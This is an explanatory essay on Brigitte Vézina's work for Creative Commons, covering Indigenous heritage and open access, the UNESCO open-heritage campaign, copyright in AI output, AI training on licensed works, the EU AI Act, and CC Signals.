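Indigenous communities object to open access for different reasons than museums do. Many collections contain photographs of ceremonies, recordings of songs and drawings of sacred objects that outsiders made long ago, often under colonial rule and without permission. Copyright in much of this material has expired. A museum that followed the simplest version of the open access argument would put the whole collection online for anyone to reuse, even on merchandise.

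The Open Culture Program held a webinar on 17 January 2024 called "Whose Open Culture? Decolonization, Indigenization, and Restitution". In her announcement for Creative Commons, Vézina wrote that the movement was growing more aware of how institutions acquire and share the heritage of Indigenous peoples, including traditional knowledge and traditional cultural expressions. The speakers discussed Indigenous sovereignty over culture and the continuing effects of colonialism. An earlier webinar in the series covered how institutions can find and replace demeaning terms that past cataloguers used in their catalogues.

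In their 2024 charter review, Zeinstra and Vézina write that an institution deciding what to publish should consider both an object's copyright status and whether other rules govern who may see and use it. They mention human remains, sacred objects and the rights of Indigenous peoples, and warn that the old charter's failure to address such matters could harm vulnerable groups.

This makes her two bodies of work largely compatible. She would let Gaultier print Botticelli's Venus without paying anyone, but would give Samoans a say over their traditional tattoo. The tattoo belongs to a living community that outsiders have often exploited, while the Uffizi was trying to charge for a Renaissance painting that copyright does not protect.

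In practice, this distinction is harder to maintain. A museum that withholds a sacred photograph relies on the same physical control as one that withholds a famous painting to sell licences, and a museum could easily cite cultural sensitivity when it is really worried about income. A sensible test would be whether the community itself wants the restriction. Finding the right people and consulting them takes time and money, but museums have to do it before publishing because nobody can recall an image once thousands of people have copied it.

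### The campaign at UNESCO

In her largest current project, Vézina is trying to get UNESCO to adopt a recommendation on open heritage. Creative Commons was promoting the idea by 2024 as TAROCH, short for Towards a Recommendation on Open Cultural Heritage. It introduced the initiative at Wikimania that year in a session it chaired with Centrum Cyfrowe, a Polish digital rights foundation, and launched a TAROCH Coalition of supporters. In 2025 the campaign set out its case in an Open Heritage Statement. In August of that year, Creative Commons announced that it had become an official UNESCO partner with consultative status, which gives it access to the organisation but no vote.

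In April 2026 Creative Commons held an "exploratory dialogue" at UNESCO House in Paris on how equitable access to heritage could help with global problems. Participants mentioned education, social inclusion, artistic creativity and climate change. For climate change, the charter review gives the examples of 16th-century navigators' logbooks, which recorded the weather, and old maps, which show how shorelines have eroded.

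Creative Commons and Québec's representation in the Canadian delegation to UNESCO then organised a smaller meeting in Paris on 29 September. About 30 people came from delegations, culture ministries, national libraries and campaign groups. Vézina and Harris write in *From Reflection to Action* (2026) that the aim was to explore whether a recommendation was feasible, and that the discussion centred on the need to start the process. So the campaign had diplomats' attention by the autumn of 2026, but UNESCO had not begun drafting a recommendation.

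Their best example is Qatar National Library, which has digitised more than 15 million pages and claims no new copyright in reproductions of public domain works. They concede that only about 1% of heritage institutions worldwide have opened collections in this way, and that the obstacles include confusing copyright rules and the cost of digital infrastructure. They conclude that the question is no longer whether open heritage can work. It clearly works for a well-funded national library, but most of the remaining 99% may be more like a town museum with two employees and no scanner.

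UNESCO's General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, could adopt a recommendation on open heritage by simple majority. States do not sign or ratify a recommendation as they would a treaty. UNESCO's constitution requires them to submit the text to their competent authorities within a year and to report on what they have done about it, but not to change their laws. Italy could therefore vote for the recommendation, file its reports and still charge for the use of images of Botticelli's works.

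Being non-binding is a weakness, but it also makes states much more likely to agree to the text. UNESCO adopted recommendations on open educational resources in 2019 and on open science in 2021, and Vézina and Harris present a recommendation on heritage as the missing third. A culture ministry can cite such a text when it drafts a policy or asks for a digitisation budget. It would help most where officials are already sympathetic.

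The General Conference meets every two years, and for open science it ordered a draft at one session and adopted the result at the next. If it did the same for heritage, starting in 2027, it could adopt a text in 2029 at the earliest. Before then, states would have to settle how far the text should protect Indigenous communities' wish to keep some heritage closed, and Vézina's experience at WIPO should help with that.

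### The commons as a bonsai

In October 2026 Vézina wrote a short essay for *Commons Stories* (2026), a series marking Creative Commons' 25th anniversary. She compares the commons, the culture and knowledge that people share and can all use, to a bonsai, which stays healthy because people prune it. If people left the commons alone, it might become a free-for-all or wither from overuse. She therefore wants "community-led boundaries", some written and some not, and decisions that people make together. She thinks the commons, unlike a bonsai, can grow without limit.

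Overuse does not wear out a digital image as it does a pasture, but the money to host the image can run out, or a community may become unwilling to share more after strangers have misused what it shared before. Shared rules make sense for both problems. The essay is only about a page long and does not explain who would make the rules when a museum, a company and an Indigenous community want different ones.

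## What has she said about copyright and AI?

Vézina thinks copyright is the wrong way to address most of the problems AI raises. She has argued that nobody should own what a machine produces without human creative input, and that developers should by default be free to train AI on any work they can lawfully access. She has said nearly all of this on behalf of Creative Commons, so it is hard to tell where her own views might differ. The best evidence of her involvement is two statements she delivered at WIPO, in 2020 and 2023, and several posts she signed, some with colleagues.

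### Copyright in AI output

In July 2020 Vézina spoke at an online WIPO meeting on AI and intellectual property. In the statement she delivered, Creative Commons (2020) opposed copyright in AI output because it has no human author and lacks originality. The organisation explained its reasoning more fully in two blog posts that August, beginning with Creative Commons' *Artificial Intelligence and Creativity*. Both posts end with a passage that repeats her statement almost word for word, so she probably helped to write them. Together with her other writing from the period, they make an argument with four premises:

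1. Copyright protects only works that have a human author.
2. A work must be original, meaning that it reflects the author's own creative choices.
3. Copyright exists to encourage people to create, and a machine needs no encouragement.
4. A new right in AI output would shrink the public domain.

The premise about authorship has the most legal support. French, German and Spanish law require a work to bear the imprint of its author's personality. Personality matters less in US law, but a US court refused to treat a macaque as an author after it photographed itself with a photographer's camera in Indonesia in 2011.

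Creative Commons illustrated originality with a program that imitates Jane Austen. The program takes the last few words it has written, finds every place they occur in her novels, and randomly picks one of the words that follow. It wrote nonsense when it used only the last word. Using the last four produced a grammatical sentence that joined a passage from *Pride and Prejudice* to another from *Sense and Sensibility*, so the more convincing imitation also took more of its text directly from Austen.

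The Austen example does not apply well to modern AI. Vézina told WIPO that AI output is "composed of snippets" of existing works. That is true of the Austen program, but a neural network learns numerical patterns from its training text and can write sentences that appear in no book. The better argument is that even a new sentence is not original in the legal sense if no person chose how to express it.

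The incentive premise seems the strongest on policy grounds. A novelist may need the prospect of royalties to spend three years on a book, but a program can produce a vast number of pictures in a day and would do so without copyright. Developers who want a return on their investment can already use patents, unfair competition law and the copyright in their software.

In *Artificial Intelligence and copyright in the cultural heritage sector*, Vézina (2021) applied the point about the public domain to museums. She expected museums to collect AI output and to generate a lot of it themselves, such as richer catalogue data. She wanted all of it to be free to use, for much the same reason that she opposes new rights in photographs of old paintings.

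In February 2020 Creative Commons had also opposed any new *sui generis* right for AI output. If states insisted on one, it wanted strict requirements for protection, a much shorter term than human authors get, and strong exceptions. That same year, Vézina proposed a *sui generis* right for Indigenous communities. The two positions are compatible because her proposal would protect people from disrespect, while the right Creative Commons opposed would mainly have protected investment.

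### The case for protecting it

The UK's 1988 copyright act protects computer-generated works. Section 9(3) treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for such a work as its author. Ireland and New Zealand have similar rules. Creative Commons replies that the section assumes some human creative involvement. That reading is doubtful, because the rule is for works with no human author, and a person can make arrangements just by paying for a computer and pressing a button. The UK rule shows that a country can have copyright without a human author, but it doesn't show that a country should. In a consultation that opened in December 2024, the British government asked whether to drop the rule.

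In a submission to the Canadian government, ITIF, an American technology policy think tank, argued for protection on the general grounds that creators deserve to benefit from their innovation and that the reward leads to more creative work, "whether the works are generated by people or computer systems". But the reward only leads to more work if somebody responds to it. A studio that spends heavily on an AI film might respond, but it would probably employ people to select, edit and arrange the material, and copyright already covers their contributions.

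American authorities have mostly agreed with Creative Commons. In February 2022 the US Copyright Office confirmed its refusal to register an image made by an AI Stephen Thaler designed, because the image had no human author, as The Illusion of More's *In Opposition to Copyright Protection for AI Works* recounts. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case a year later.

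Cases where a person uses AI as a tool are harder to decide. According to an official US analysis quoted in Techdirt's *AI Is Making Many People Rethink Copyright* (2025), copyright can cover output when a human has determined its expressive elements, but prompts alone are unlikely to be enough. Wolters Kluwer's *AI and Copyright*, a scholar's blog post, suggests asking whether the machine's autonomy broke the causal link between the person and the result, which might happen even with a very detailed prompt. COMMUNIA's *Policy paper #22 against new exclusive rights for AI-generated outputs* argues that existing EU law is clear enough to settle such cases.

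Creative Commons has become more open to these mixed cases. In 2020 it called the human involvement in its Austen examples "solely mechanical". By February 2023, in *This Is Not a Bicycle*, it accepted that a person with enough practice could use an image generator to realise an artistic vision. It opposed copyright in AI output only "absent significant and direct human creative input".

### Training on a non-commercial photograph

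Suppose a photographer puts a picture online under a Creative Commons licence that allows only non-commercial use, and a company copies it, along with millions of others, to train an image generator that it plans to sell. The licence matters only if the company would otherwise need the copyright holder's permission, so it might not forbid this use, even though many people would expect it to.

Vézina and Sarah Hinchliff Pearson, a lawyer at Creative Commons, explained this in March 2021 in *Should CC-Licensed Content be Used to Train AI?* The company can ignore the non-commercial condition if an exception to copyright covers the training. Otherwise the condition applies, and according to Creative Commons' later guidance, every stage from copying the picture to sharing the trained model must be free of commercial gain.

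EU law has two copyright exceptions for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large amounts of text, images or data. Article 3 of the 2019 copyright directive lets research organisations and cultural heritage institutions mine works for scientific research. Article 4 lets anyone mine works for any purpose, including profit, unless the rights holder has expressly opted out. For online material, the opt-out must normally be in a form that software can read. Both exceptions require lawful access to the work. After a valid opt-out, the provider of a general-purpose AI model needs the rights holder's authorisation to mine the work, as the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Act* explains.

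| Who trains on the photograph | Does the non-commercial condition apply? |
|---|---|
| An EU university, for scientific research | No, because Article 3 covers the training even if the photographer has opted out |
| An EU company, if the photographer has not opted out | No, because Article 4 covers the training |
| An EU company, if the photographer has opted out | Yes, so the company needs separate permission |
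| A US company | Only if the training is not fair use, a flexible exception that depends on the facts |

The non-commercial label probably does not count as an opt-out, since it only limits what the licence permits. According to Creative Commons' *Understanding CC Licenses and Generative AI* (2023), there are strong arguments that most AI training would be fair use in the US. A stricter licence might therefore stop a small publisher from printing the lighthouse picture on a calendar without stopping the AI company.

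At WIPO in 2020, and again with Pearson in 2021, Vézina argued that training AI on copyrighted works should be "non-infringing by default" if the developer had lawful access to them. She said broad access could reduce bias in AI and help education and research. In 2024 she signed a Creative Commons post about a possible "books data commons", a widely accessible set of digitised books for training AI.

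In the 2020 statement she also said that these uses "do not compete with the original works in any market". This is the weakest part of her case, because she also described AI output there as statistically similar to the works it learned from, or even indistinguishable from them, and output like that could easily compete with them. Copying the lighthouse picture may do no harm in itself, but the company copies it to sell pictures, perhaps to magazines that used to buy them from photographers.

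She and Pearson also discussed IBM's use of Creative Commons-licensed photographs to train facial recognition software. In 2019 it emerged that IBM had used photographs from a collection of about a million on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, without asking the photographers or the people pictured. Vézina and Pearson wrote that the licences deal with copyright, not privacy or ethics, and called for a community-led approach to those questions. Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on online education, complained on Downes.ca that Creative Commons was "punting this one".

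He had a point, because the post offered more discussion but no rule. Still, stronger copyright would not have solved the problem, because it would have belonged to the photographers. It would have done as little for the people whose faces IBM used as copyright did for the Wik Apalech dancers. The discussion did go ahead, and *The Future of Open Webinar Recap & Recording* (Anukem and Vézina, 2021) reported on four Creative Commons working groups, one of which dealt with AI and open content.

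### What the EU's AI Act requires

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to add copyright transparency duties to the draft AI Act. Vézina spoke that month on a Brussels panel with rights holders and an AI developer. Creative Commons was the only civil society organisation there, according to its post *CC Joins Key AI Panel in Brussels*. In AI lab's podcast interview *1:1 with Brigitte Vézina*, she called the Parliament's wording ambiguous and said she wanted more transparency without "an undue and unreasonable burden on AI developers".

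That October, Creative Commons and COMMUNIA published the *CC and Communia Statement on Transparency in the EU AI Act* (2023), which other groups also signed. They wanted developers to be open about all their training data, not just the copyrighted works, without having to list every item. They also asked for lighter duties for small companies, non-commercial developers and open-source projects, because heavy duties could leave a few large firms in control of AI.

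They got much of what they wanted. Article 53 of the Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks, to have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including a way to identify and respect opt-outs. They must also publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the content they trained on. Both duties apply to providers of open-source models too. Under the Act's timetable, the duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them in August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

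In *On Openness & Copyright, EU AI Act Final Version* (2023), Creative Commons suggested that a developer might satisfy the summary duty by saying it used web data from Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages. That would be nearly useless to the lighthouse photographer, who would learn that her website might be in the archive but not whether the company had used her picture. Creative Commons and COMMUNIA maintained that nobody needs an itemised list to check whether developers respect opt-outs. A regulator that can inspect a developer's systems may not need one, but an individual photographer can't inspect them. A searchable index might serve her better than a short summary or a list of billions of files.

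Creative Commons was also uneasy about the Act's reach outside the EU. A provider that offers a model in the EU must follow these rules even if it trained the model elsewhere, so the strictest law could become the global standard.

When the Parliament adopted the Act, Vézina and her colleague Mark Foster signed the organisation's response, *EU adopts landmark Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024). They wanted the EU's new AI Office to develop a standard for opt-outs and to clarify what "sufficiently detailed" means. They also warned against "any fundamental revisions" of the two mining exceptions.

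### Creators who want consent or payment

Many creators think AI companies should have to ask before using their work, and pay for it. The Federation of Screenwriters in Europe's *The FSE at the European Parliament* presents the case of about 10,000 screenwriters in 26 countries who want to keep making a living from their craft. Björn Ulvaeus of ABBA has warned against setting aside creators' interests in the rush to AI, according to Publishers Weekly's *Publishers Join Growing AI Protest Movement Across Europe*.

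They have good reason to be unhappy with the opt-out. The photographer has to know it exists and express it in the right technical form. She may have no control over copies other people have posted, and a late opt-out does not remove her picture from a model already trained on it. Open Future's *Sustaining original content in the age of generative AI* reports that Tiemo Wölken, a member of the European Parliament, said the opt-out "isn't working" and that only large rights holders can defend their interests.

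The European Parliament took up much of this case in March 2026, when it voted by 460 to 71, with 88 abstentions, for a resolution calling for transparency, fair payment and a way for rights holders to keep their work out of training (European Parliament, *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector*). It considers current copyright law insufficient for licensing works to AI developers and wants an additional legal framework (European Parliament, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*). Axel Voss, who led the work on the resolution, argues that clear licensing rules would also help developers, who would then know what they could use (CEPIC, *Protecting copyrighted work and the EU's creative sector*).

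The resolution is not law. Parliament's report would also leave room for non-commercial research by universities and heritage institutions, which Open Future's *Copyright, AI, and the Limits of Voluntary Licensing* welcomed. But by June 2026 the Commission was working on a survey about the copyright directive and a new copyright initiative, according to COMMUNIA's *Video Recording of Copyright Liability and the Knowledge Ecosystem* (2026). The exception for commercial mining, which Vézina and Foster wanted to keep, could therefore still change.

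In another Creative Commons statement at WIPO, in September 2023, Vézina said that some creators saw AI as a serious threat to their livelihoods, while others, including more than 70 artists who had signed an open letter, were already working with it. She wanted WIPO to help develop norms that give creators more choice, but not to expand copyright, which she called "a rather blunt tool" and "not a social safety net". She asked how creators could be fairly rewarded but did not propose an answer. Copyright payments might not achieve this, since a fee shared among the makers of millions of pictures could leave each of them with very little.

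### CC Signals

Creative Commons now wants to give people an option between sharing everything and sharing nothing. In *CC License Guidance*, published in September 2026, it concedes that the only sure way to keep AI from using a work is not to share it. Creative Commons thanked Vézina for substantial contributions to editing the guidance. The organisation is developing CC Signals, a framework that will let people state when and how they want AI to use their work. According to Willige (2025), in *What is Creative Commons*, its chief executive, Anna Tumadóttir, has proposed basing the use of shared material on reciprocity, so that those who benefit from it give something back.

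Tumadóttir explained the change later that September in *A Principled Approach as the Sands Shift* (2026). In 2020 Creative Commons had asked for "broad and unfettered access" to works for training. Tumadóttir still wants strong protection for uses in the public interest, but she also wants people who share their work to have a real say in what happens to it, because she fears they will otherwise stop sharing. She asks when norms are enough and when the commons needs enforceable conditions.

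Vézina had already argued parts of this. She insisted on human authorship in 2020, as Tumadóttir still does. In 2021, she and Pearson warned that worries about AI gave some creators a reason not to share. In 2023, she told WIPO that copyright is not a "community governance mechanism", and Tumadóttir now makes a similar point. The search for enforceable conditions appears to be newer. Vézina does not seem to have said publicly how they would work, although the community-led boundaries in her bonsai essay fit the idea.

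If CC Signals only express a preference, a company can ignore them. Binding terms on a website would have the same gap as the festival contracts WIPO recommended, because a company could get the lighthouse picture somewhere else.
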